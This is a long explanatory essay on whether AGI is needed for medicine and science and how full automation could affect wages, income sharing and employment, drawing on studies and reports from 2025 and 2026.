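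If AI makes a worker ten times as productive, her job is safe only if there is demand for ten times the output. An employer who wanted only twice as much would need a fifth of the current workers. Amodei has argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

Anthropic's own offices may be the best place to see people becoming a bottleneck for AI agents. By August 2026, its employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, which range from 12 hours in marketing to 424 hours in engineering and research, far more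 than the 168 hours in a week.

Anthropic's engineers don't read everything their agents produce. Instead, they build agents that sort other agents' requests, or have one agent review another's work. The share of employees' sessions spent managing agents this way rose from 10% to 22%. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Anthropic's engineers are moving towards the observer end of that scale, where the user contributes much less to the work than a collaborator does.

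Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presents the need for people as either a bottleneck that slows productivity or a force multiplier that keeps everyone employed, though it can be both. By Brynjolfsson's reasoning, a worker who is the bottleneck has the same bargaining power as any worker who complements AI, because the firm can't produce more without her. But the more AI agents are waiting for her approval, the more her employer would save by finding a way to do without it.

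How long she keeps that position depends mainly on whether a machine can check the work. A computer can test whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so people may soon add little to those checks. It is harder to test automatically whether a product is worth building or a patient would accept a treatment. Supervision is worth paying for while people catch mistakes that the AI misses. If they start to make the results worse, as people did in the hotel-review experiment, a firm will get better results, and get them sooner, without them.

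*Working with AI* (2026), based on Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs so far but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, as Brynjolfsson would have predicted. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites a finding that employment at firms grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, though growing firms may also be more likely to buy it. In Anthropic's own economic model, wages hold up in moderate scenarios and knowledge workers lose out only in the fastest ones.

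Anthropic offers an example of AI creating new tasks. A team that used to write short pieces of text for its website automated that work in the spring and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. But Anthropic is growing quickly and has plenty of other jobs. A firm with stable sales might have had nothing for the team to do.

The people losing out at Anthropic are mostly those it no longer hires. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical recruits. Managers now want people who have good judgement and can work independently, and agents can do many of the well-defined tasks that juniors used to learn on. Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Each firm can hope to recruit people its competitors have trained, so none has much reason to pay for training.

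## Do medicine and science need AGI?

Cures are probably the most attractive benefit AI companies promise from AGI. But AI can help cure a disease without being able to do most paid work. Specialised models have predicted the shapes of proteins, designed a drug now in its final round of trials, helped radiologists find cancers and improved hurricane forecasts. General-purpose models are catching up in protein design and have overtaken specialised ones in mathematics, so breadth is useful to science. But the slowest part of medicine is testing drugs on people, and more intelligence speeds that up much less than it speeds up drug design.

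### What specialised systems have achieved

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence. In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a contest for such predictions, gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

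The other half went to David Baker, whose laboratory designs proteins that don't exist in nature. In 2023 it published RFdiffusion, a specialised model that does roughly the reverse of AlphaFold. A researcher specifies what the new protein should attach to, and the model generates a shape that might do it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with the small molecules that make up most drugs.

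Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used two specialised systems to find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. One system searched data on diseased tissue and identified a protein to block, TNIK, and the other proposed molecules that might block it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug with 71 patients in China. By the end, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 people, so luck may explain part of the difference.

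In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading their breast scans. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the usual practice there. In the other, software scored every scan for risk, then sent the riskiest to two radiologists and most of the rest to one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, and that AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, and it will take longer to find out whether fewer women die.

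In interim results from the same trial, radiologists did 44% less reading, so a specialised model can replace labour as well as assist it.

DeepMind's hurricane model learned from decades of weather records and thousands of past storms, whereas older models calculate the physics of the atmosphere step by step. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. That gives a coastal town an extra day to evacuate. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for this season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. The center's forecasters use it as one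 of their tools and still issue the forecast themselves.

All these systems had good data to learn from, and most had a clear way to score an answer. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had published over half a century, and hurricane forecasts can be checked against the actual storm within days. Nobody has a comparable archive for the causes of Alzheimer's disease, and researchers disagree about what it should record. Problems like this are the best argument for more general AI systems.

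### What general-purpose models have added

Until recently, designing a protein with AI required a specialised model. The strongest evidence that this is changing is OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed small proteins to attach to five targets, including one that tumours use to hide from the immune system. It worked out their shapes by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI's partner Onava then made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their target.

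Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which candidates to send to the laboratory, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also notes that the original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some targets are much easier than others. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for one target and only one was for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report.

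The lower rate can also be good enough to start a drug project, because laboratories test hundreds of designs at once. At 10.9%, a laboratory has to test about nine designs for each success, compared with about five at 19%.

On a computer benchmark for building a protein around a fixed fragment, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised answers may have affected some of its benchmarks and that its models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, the problem AlphaFold solved. OpenAI wrote of its earlier specialised protein model that computer tests of this kind "are often of limited value", so the laboratory results deserve more weight.

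In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude models designed working proteins for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of individual designs worked. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, explains that Claude got these results by running RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and other specialised models that protein designers already use every day. Anthropic also gave Claude a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) explaining how to run such a project, including which tools to use and which scores to trust.

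Claude made the design decisions without a person, but it had access to a great deal of human expertise and used specialised software for the calculations. Horsman thinks the real advance is that people who aren't protein designers can now run these tools by asking in ordinary language. That is a good reason to want general-purpose models and to keep building specialised ones.

Mathematics provides better evidence for generality. In 2024 DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. A year later, general-purpose language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946.

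The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with that spacing gives nearly 2*n*, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Shrinking the grid so that five steps make one unit gives nearly 6*n*. Each point well inside the grid is then one unit from 12 others, of which four are five steps away along a row or column and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other.

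Erdős showed that a cleverly scaled grid makes the count grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that for any arrangement, the count would grow more slowly than *n* to the power 1 + ε, however small a positive number ε is. Mathematicians tried for 80 years to prove this, but OpenAI's model disproved it. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

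Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, leads a group in Cambridge that has taken a more specialised approach, trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that language models can now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for its work.

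This is a success for general methods, and a reason to be cautious about calling a scientific problem too specialised for them. But a new drug, unlike a proof, needs years of testing on people.

### One drug, from target to approval

Rentosertib is a useful test of how much time AI can save because it has gone through nearly every stage of drug development. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to go from starting the search for a target to choosing a molecule.

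| Stage | Dates for rentosertib | What sets the pace | Does faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 2019 to early 2021 | Analysis, and making and testing molecules | Yes, greatly |
| Safety tests on animals and healthy volunteers | 2021 to 2023 | How quickly bodies react to the drug | A little |
| Phase 2, the first trial on patients | 2023 to 2024 | Finding patients and treating them for 12 weeks | A little |
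| Preparing for Phase 3 | Late 2024 to September 2026 | Regulators, money and manufacturing | Partly, through planning and paperwork |
| Phase 3 and approval | September 2026 to about 2030 | Enrolling patients, following them, and official review | Mainly if it produces a better drug |

The last date is an estimate. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), the company called this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the trial's lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things go well. That would bring the whole process to ten or eleven years.

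*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimated that drug companies normally took about four and a half years to get from a target to a molecule ready for safety testing. By that standard, specialised AI has already saved about three years. An AGI that did the same work instantly could save at most another 18 months, which is less than the gap between the Phase 2 results and the start of Phase 3.

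Intelligence could also help more drugs succeed. Most drugs that enter trials are never approved. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2021), an American industry association, calculated success rates for the previous decade in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*. About 52% of drugs passed Phase 1, 29% of those passed Phase 2, and 58% of those passed Phase 3. Regulators approved 91% of those that passed all three. Overall, 7.9% of the drugs that entered trials were approved, so companies had to start trials of nearly 13 drugs for each approval.

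Phase 2 is the biggest obstacle because it is usually where researchers discover that blocking their target doesn't help patients. If AI chose targets so well that the success rate in Phase 2 doubled, companies would need to start about six drugs instead of 13 to get one approved. This would do more for medicine than designing each molecule faster.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, looked for signs of such an improvement up to the end of 2023. They found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, much better than usual, but only 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2, close to the normal rate. The AI of that period therefore seems to have been good at designing safe molecules but no better than people at identifying which targets matter, though ten drugs is a very small sample.

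Choosing a drug target means combining genetics, cell biology, past trial results and doctors' observations of their patients, so a broader system might do it better. This is the most persuasive medical argument for generality, but nobody has yet shown in trials that general-purpose models can do it.

A more effective drug would also need a smaller trial, because the number of patients required to detect a benefit falls with the square of the size of the benefit. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients, which by conventional statistical standards could mean about 64 in each group instead of 256. Amodei's hopes for rapid cures depend partly on improvements of this kind.

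The rule is different for safety. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that fewer than about one patient in 1,000 will have it. With 300 patients, they can rule out only side effects that occur in more than about one patient in 100. A clever AI system might predict some side effects from a drug's chemistry, but regulators would need a long record of correct predictions before they accepted them in place of tests on patients.

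Governments can shorten the later stages without any advance in AI. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, after a trial of about 30,000 people. Governments had paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies overlapped stages they would normally complete one at a time. Infections were so common that a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups showed up within months. Pulmonary fibrosis progresses slowly and affects far fewer people, so money alone couldn't make a rentosertib trial that fast.

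### A specialised programme or an AGI programme?

Suppose a government wants more treatments for lung disease. It could fund specialised models, the data to train them and more clinical trials. Or it could leave the problem to companies building AGI and expect their systems to solve it.

The specialised programme can start today, but it has to begin almost from scratch on each new kind of problem. An AGI programme would need a breakthrough first, and its drugs would then go through the same trials. It would produce more and better ideas, and would help with the planning and paperwork between trials. *Carterra supports AI‑designed protein study with HT-SPR platforms* (Pinching, 2026) reports that Claude designed working proteins in days instead of weeks or months, which moved the bottleneck to laboratory testing. If AI produces ten times as many good candidates, the next bottleneck will be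 finding enough patients for the trials.

The costs differ enormously but are hard to compare fairly. DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold that won the 2020 contest in about eleven days on 128 processor cores. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) puts the median cost of a new drug at $985 million, including failures. At the lower estimate of $637 billion, Anthropic's computing commitments would pay for nearly 650 drugs at that price.

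Few of Anthropic's customers are trying to cure diseases, though, so counting all this as medical spending would be wrong. Once a general-purpose model exists, a laboratory can use it quite cheaply. Horsman puts the computing for Claude's multi-target protein project at 12,500 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $37,500 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. He guesses that the laboratory tests cost another $100,000 or more.

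AlphaFold's training costs don't include the cost of producing the data it learned from. A common estimate is that determining one protein structure by experiment costs about $100,000, so replacing the 170,000 structures it learned from would cost roughly $17 billion. Public funders had paid for most of them long before DeepMind needed them. A government that wanted a similar tool for a disease could pay for careful measurements and publish them, and general-purpose models could learn from these data too.

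The clearest reason to prefer specialised systems is that they have fewer unwanted abilities. AlphaFold can't write malware, run a fraud or do an accountant's job. General-purpose models acquire new abilities together, including ones that a cancer researcher has no use for. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as an assistant for scientists, but found that it can also find and exploit unknown flaws in software, which meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, tested an earlier model with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a model that is very good at carrying out protein-design projects and scored higher than any predecessor on three of four tests of knowledge relevant to misuse.

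But a narrow system can still be dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers took a specialised model that normally avoids poisonous molecules and made it look for them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. A specialised model is still easier to restrict than a general one, because a company can limit a drug-design program to a few hundred laboratories without cutting off people who use AI for everyday tasks such as email.

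Medicine has options between AlphaFold and a machine that outperforms people at most paid work. Claude's protein project combined a broad model with specialised ones, and a scientist could use the same combination as a tool while making the important decisions herself. Another option is Bengio's planned AI for science, which would pursue no goals of its own. The medical evidence is a good reason to build capable general-purpose models, but not to replace accountants or make the models highly autonomous, both of which are part of AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. If choosing targets requires a system that broad and independent, the case for AGI will be stronger, but the trials will still take years.

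### Does anybody need to understand the answer?

Some scientists object to AI that solves problems for them, even when its solutions are correct. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies harm the subject by treating its famous problems as a benchmark. AI had solved one of the biggest of those problems a week earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

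A famous problem used to be a good test of understanding because nobody could solve it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they were fit for a textbook. The medallists fear that companies rushing to announce solutions will skip this work, and that students will no longer develop their skills on problems that a machine can solve first. They accept that AI could also speed up real understanding, but think this depends largely on the people who control it.

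Gowers gives a childhood example of what could be lost. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered that repeatedly taking the differences between successive cubes eventually gives a row of sixes. When he met the idea again in lessons, he understood it much better because he had found it himself. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, worries in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians will lose this direct experience of understanding. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares this experience to searching library shelves, where people often found something more interesting than the book they had come for.

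Gowers nevertheless refused to sign. He thinks that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, want to understand in order to solve problems, and he doesn't consider either group wrong. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen replies that universities can simply give jobs and prestige to people who explain what AI has proved. He also expects more funding for mathematics. Rewarding explanation would help, but universities have been slow to do it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish.

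Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives the other response. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since people use many things they don't fully understand. Patients and engineers could reply to the medallists even more simply that they need an answer that works, regardless of who understands it.

This reply is rather weak for the mathematics that prompted the declaration. Engineers did not need to know how many pairs of points can be one unit apart, and aircraft designers simulated airflow for decades without a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In such cases, most of the practical value comes from the methods, which are useful only if a person or machine can apply them elsewhere.

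The reply is much stronger in medicine. Surgeons have used anaesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still don't fully know how they work. Understanding how a drug works helps researchers find the next one and predict whom it might harm. But someone whose lungs are scarring needs to know whether rentosertib will help, and a Phase 3 trial can show that even if nobody can explain why.

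## Would people be better off if machines did most paid work?

A bolder argument for AGI than the promise of cures is that people would be better off if machines did nearly all paid work, because the economy would grow so much that nobody would need a wage. Economic models predict enormous growth once machines can do everything, with most of the income going to whoever owns the machines. The models differ on whether wages would fall. So the answer depends mainly on who owns the machines or can tax them. It also depends on whether people can live well when nobody needs them at work, and studies of the unemployed are weaker evidence on that than one might expect.

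### A wage set by the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to pay in the long run if computers can do every kind of valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Defining AGI as the ability to do all valuable work sets a higher bar than OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

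His model divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, growing food and advancing science. It can grow without more "supplementary" work, which might include crafts, hospitality and live performance. (Restrepo called this "accessory" work in an earlier draft.)

Suppose computers did half of the bottleneck tasks and people did the other half. Computing power would keep doubling while the number of people stayed roughly the same, so computers could soon do far more of their half than the economy could use. It would then be profitable to move some computers to the people's tasks, and eventually computers would be doing every bottleneck task. People could still work alongside them, but no employer would pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could do the same job. The same limit applies to supplementary work,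 because a higher wage would make it worth automating.

In the simplest case, where all workers have the same skills and all work is a bottleneck, output is *A*(*Q* + *hN*), where *Q* is total computing power, *N* is the number of workers, *h* is the computing power needed to reproduce one worker, and *A* is the output per unit of computing power. Each worker earns *Ah*. Workers' share of national income is *hN*/(*Q* + *hN*), which tends to zero as *Q* grows.

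For example, suppose the world has 4 billion workers, and the computing power needed to do one worker's job produces $20,000 a year. That is a little more than today's average pay, if Mechanize is right that the world's wages total $60 trillion a year.

| Number of workers that computers could reproduce | World output per year | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | $160 trillion | $20,000 | 50% |
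| 36 billion | $800 trillion | $20,000 | 10% |
| 396 billion | $8,000 trillion | $20,000 | 1% |

The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) estimates that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, given software as capable and efficient as a human brain. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that continued, it would reach the first row of the table in about seven years and the last in about 13. But someone would have to write the software and supply the electricity, and few trends of this kind last through another 15 doublings.

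In the table, the wage stays the same while the labour share falls sharply, so a tiny labour share doesn't by itself mean that workers are poor. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He imagines moving a few of them to a zone without AGI, where they would produce as much as they did before. A competitive economy already employs people where they add the most value, so they must already earn at least that much outside the zone.

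This argument assumes that skill and computing are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that wages and income from land, combined, would still rise, but a worker who rents her home would not receive the income from land.

His result is also about total wages, so individuals can still lose. Once software can do the last task that only a surgeon could do, the surgeon's pay falls to the cost of the computing needed for the same work. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. But pay can drop suddenly if there is already plenty of computing when the software starts to work.

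### How wages could fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less optimistic about wages. In their model, production requires many small tasks that need different amounts of computing, and AI automates those that need the least first. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises pay, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers it. Investment in machines and buildings also raises pay, because it makes the remaining human tasks scarcer by comparison. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

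| Scenario | What AI takes over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

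In Korinek and Suh's model, output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario. With the numbers they chose, wages after full automation are a little more than a third of their starting level. In the scenario with a bout of automation, wages collapse even though people never run out of things that only they can do.

Restrepo's guarantee doesn't hold here because workers need equipment, and the people who own it may find more profitable investments. If a robot farmhand earns investors more than a tractor with a human driver, they will stop replacing worn-out tractors, and the drivers will become less productive. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress "labor-depleting".

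Limits on natural resources could make things worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh assume that a fixed resource such as minerals earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' actual share of income below 5% and doubt that resource limits will halt growth soon. But even a small share is enough to stop wages from rising if machines are perfect substitutes for people and technology improves both equally.

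Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in some work, because machines will be used for more valuable tasks. Korinek (2024) answers in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides gain from trade, and the terms can still get much worse for one of them. Horses, for example, still had a comparative advantage in some work after the combustion engine was invented, but the value of their work fell.

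Trammell and Korinek note, more hopefully, that total spending on horses has not approached zero, even though horses now do a much smaller share of the world's work, because people like horses. People may also keep wanting human childminders, athletes, priests and therapists. If so, machines are imperfect substitutes for people, and wages could rise quickly as everyone else gets richer. Korinek and Suh find that wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

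Forecasts of wages after AGI therefore depend heavily on how much extra people in a very rich society would pay to have a human do the work. Korinek expects this preference for humans to weaken as machines improve and younger customers get used to them. That seems likely for tax advice but less likely for football.

### Mechanize's case for life after work

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, want full automation as soon as possible, even though they expect wages to collapse, perhaps to less than a person needs to survive. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that people also live on investments, rent and pensions. They think a tenfold increase in output is a very conservative estimate for an economy with trillions of digital workers and robots. They also expect AI to cure chronic diseases and perhaps reverse ageing,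 so people would have longer to enjoy the wealth.

Barnett and colleagues compare the end of work with the end of child labour. Farming families once needed their children's work to get by. Machines made these families richer, so they could afford to stop sending children to work. Governments then built schools and outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues think people may one day see adult work the same way, as unnecessary or even inhumane.

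The decline of child labour is a good comparison for the status of people without jobs. Nobody pities children for not working, because nobody expects them to work. It is a much worse comparison for income. Children could stop working because their parents earned more and supported them, but adults without wages would need someone else to support them.

Their other comparison is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. In this comparison, AI would do the migrants' work and everyone would live like Qatari citizens. But Qataris are rich because their state owns a huge gas field and pays benefits mainly to citizens. The migrants live in the same country but have no claim on the gas income, and many people could end up in the same position if they had no claim on what the machines produce.

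### Would the gains be shared?

Barnett and colleagues give three reasons to expect the wealth from automation to be shared. First, most families own some assets, and in an economy made so rich by automation, even small holdings should be enough to retire on. Second, developed countries have raised public social spending from less than 10% of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today. Third, if the rich had much control over politics, they would already have abolished progressive taxes.

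The argument from assets is the weakest, at least for the United States, where the poorer half of households own about 2.5% of household wealth. The growth of social spending is better evidence, but that spending grew in countries that needed their citizens' work and could tax their wages. People whose work nobody needs have less bargaining power, as Brynjolfsson argued in "The Turing Trap", and they may lose political influence too.

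Mechanize suggests that if American output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year through Social Security. But payroll taxes fund Social Security, and they would disappear if people no longer earned wages.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that America taxes labour at about 30% and equipment and software at about 5%. As a rough illustration, suppose labour earns $60 of every $100 of income and all income from capital is taxed at 5%. The government would collect $20, of which $18 would come from labour. If income grew tenfold to $1,000 and nearly all of it went to capital, the government would collect about $50, only two and a half times as much. Other kinds of capital are taxed at more than 5%, so the real shortfall would be smaller, but revenue won't keep pace with the economy unless Congress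 changes what it taxes.

Barnett and colleagues are confident only that citizens of high-income democracies would share in the gains from automation, and only about one person in six lives in a high-income country, democratic or not. Governments of rich countries give roughly 0.3% of national income in foreign aid, a tiny fraction of what they spend on their own citizens.

Sharing would at least be affordable. In the second row of the table above, doubling every worker's $20,000 would cost 10% of world output, and in the last row it would cost 1%. Korinek writes that a "small sliver" of the extra output could compensate everyone whose wages fall, though he warns that the politics may be difficult. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

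Altman (2021) proposed something between the two in *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give 2.5% of their market value in shares to a national fund, landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value, and every adult would receive an equal payment. He estimated that Americans could get about $13,500 each per year after a decade. The plan's great merit is that it would spread ownership gradually and before wages collapsed. But it would pay only Americans, so most of the world's people would get nothing.

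*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a solution to that problem: AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. They would have to keep that promise until the profits arrived, and AI companies have already dropped promises that would have cost them less.

Alaska has tested public ownership on a small scale. It invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Most Alaskans could manage because they also had wages or pensions. People who lived entirely on such a dividend would need much stronger legal protection, such as shares in their own names that a legislature couldn't easily take back.

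Full automation would therefore make it cheap to give everyone a good income, but wouldn't guarantee that this happens. *Life after work* proposes no new tax or fund. If its prediction that wages will collapse is right, it makes sense to arrange how income will be shared before full automation, and to automate more slowly if that takes time. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could greatly benefit workers, although society would give up a growing part of its potential output.

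### What had happened to jobs by late 2026

AI has not yet caused job losses across the whole American economy, but it may already be making careers harder for young people to start. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs other firms' payrolls. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, up to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups, ranked by how much of the work language models could affect.

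From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

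Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mainly to complement their own work. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries Dashboard*, employment has fallen among young software developers and customer service workers but has grown among young home health aides.

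Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. With the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks other factors probably caused the earlier declines. High interest rates are one possible cause. But on the same measure the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so AI is now a more plausible explanation than it was a year ago.

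The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that also finds a decline in junior employment. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations aren't losing their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, write that AI's effects on the economy as a whole may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

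The main recent evidence on the other side comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). They used the government's monthly household survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, but this broader measure did not rise significantly either.

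These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, while ADP's data show one fewer young programmer. The household survey also covers far fewer young workers than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest change, but its results make a collapse in graduate employment very unlikely.

Call centres are one of the industries most exposed to AI. Revelio Labs (2026), a company that analyses workforce data, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for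 less pay.

However, the Philippine industry association says that its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, 2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its figure includes firms that do other office work. Employment can also grow in the Philippines while it falls worldwide, if companies in rich countries cut costs by moving some call-centre jobs abroad and automating others.

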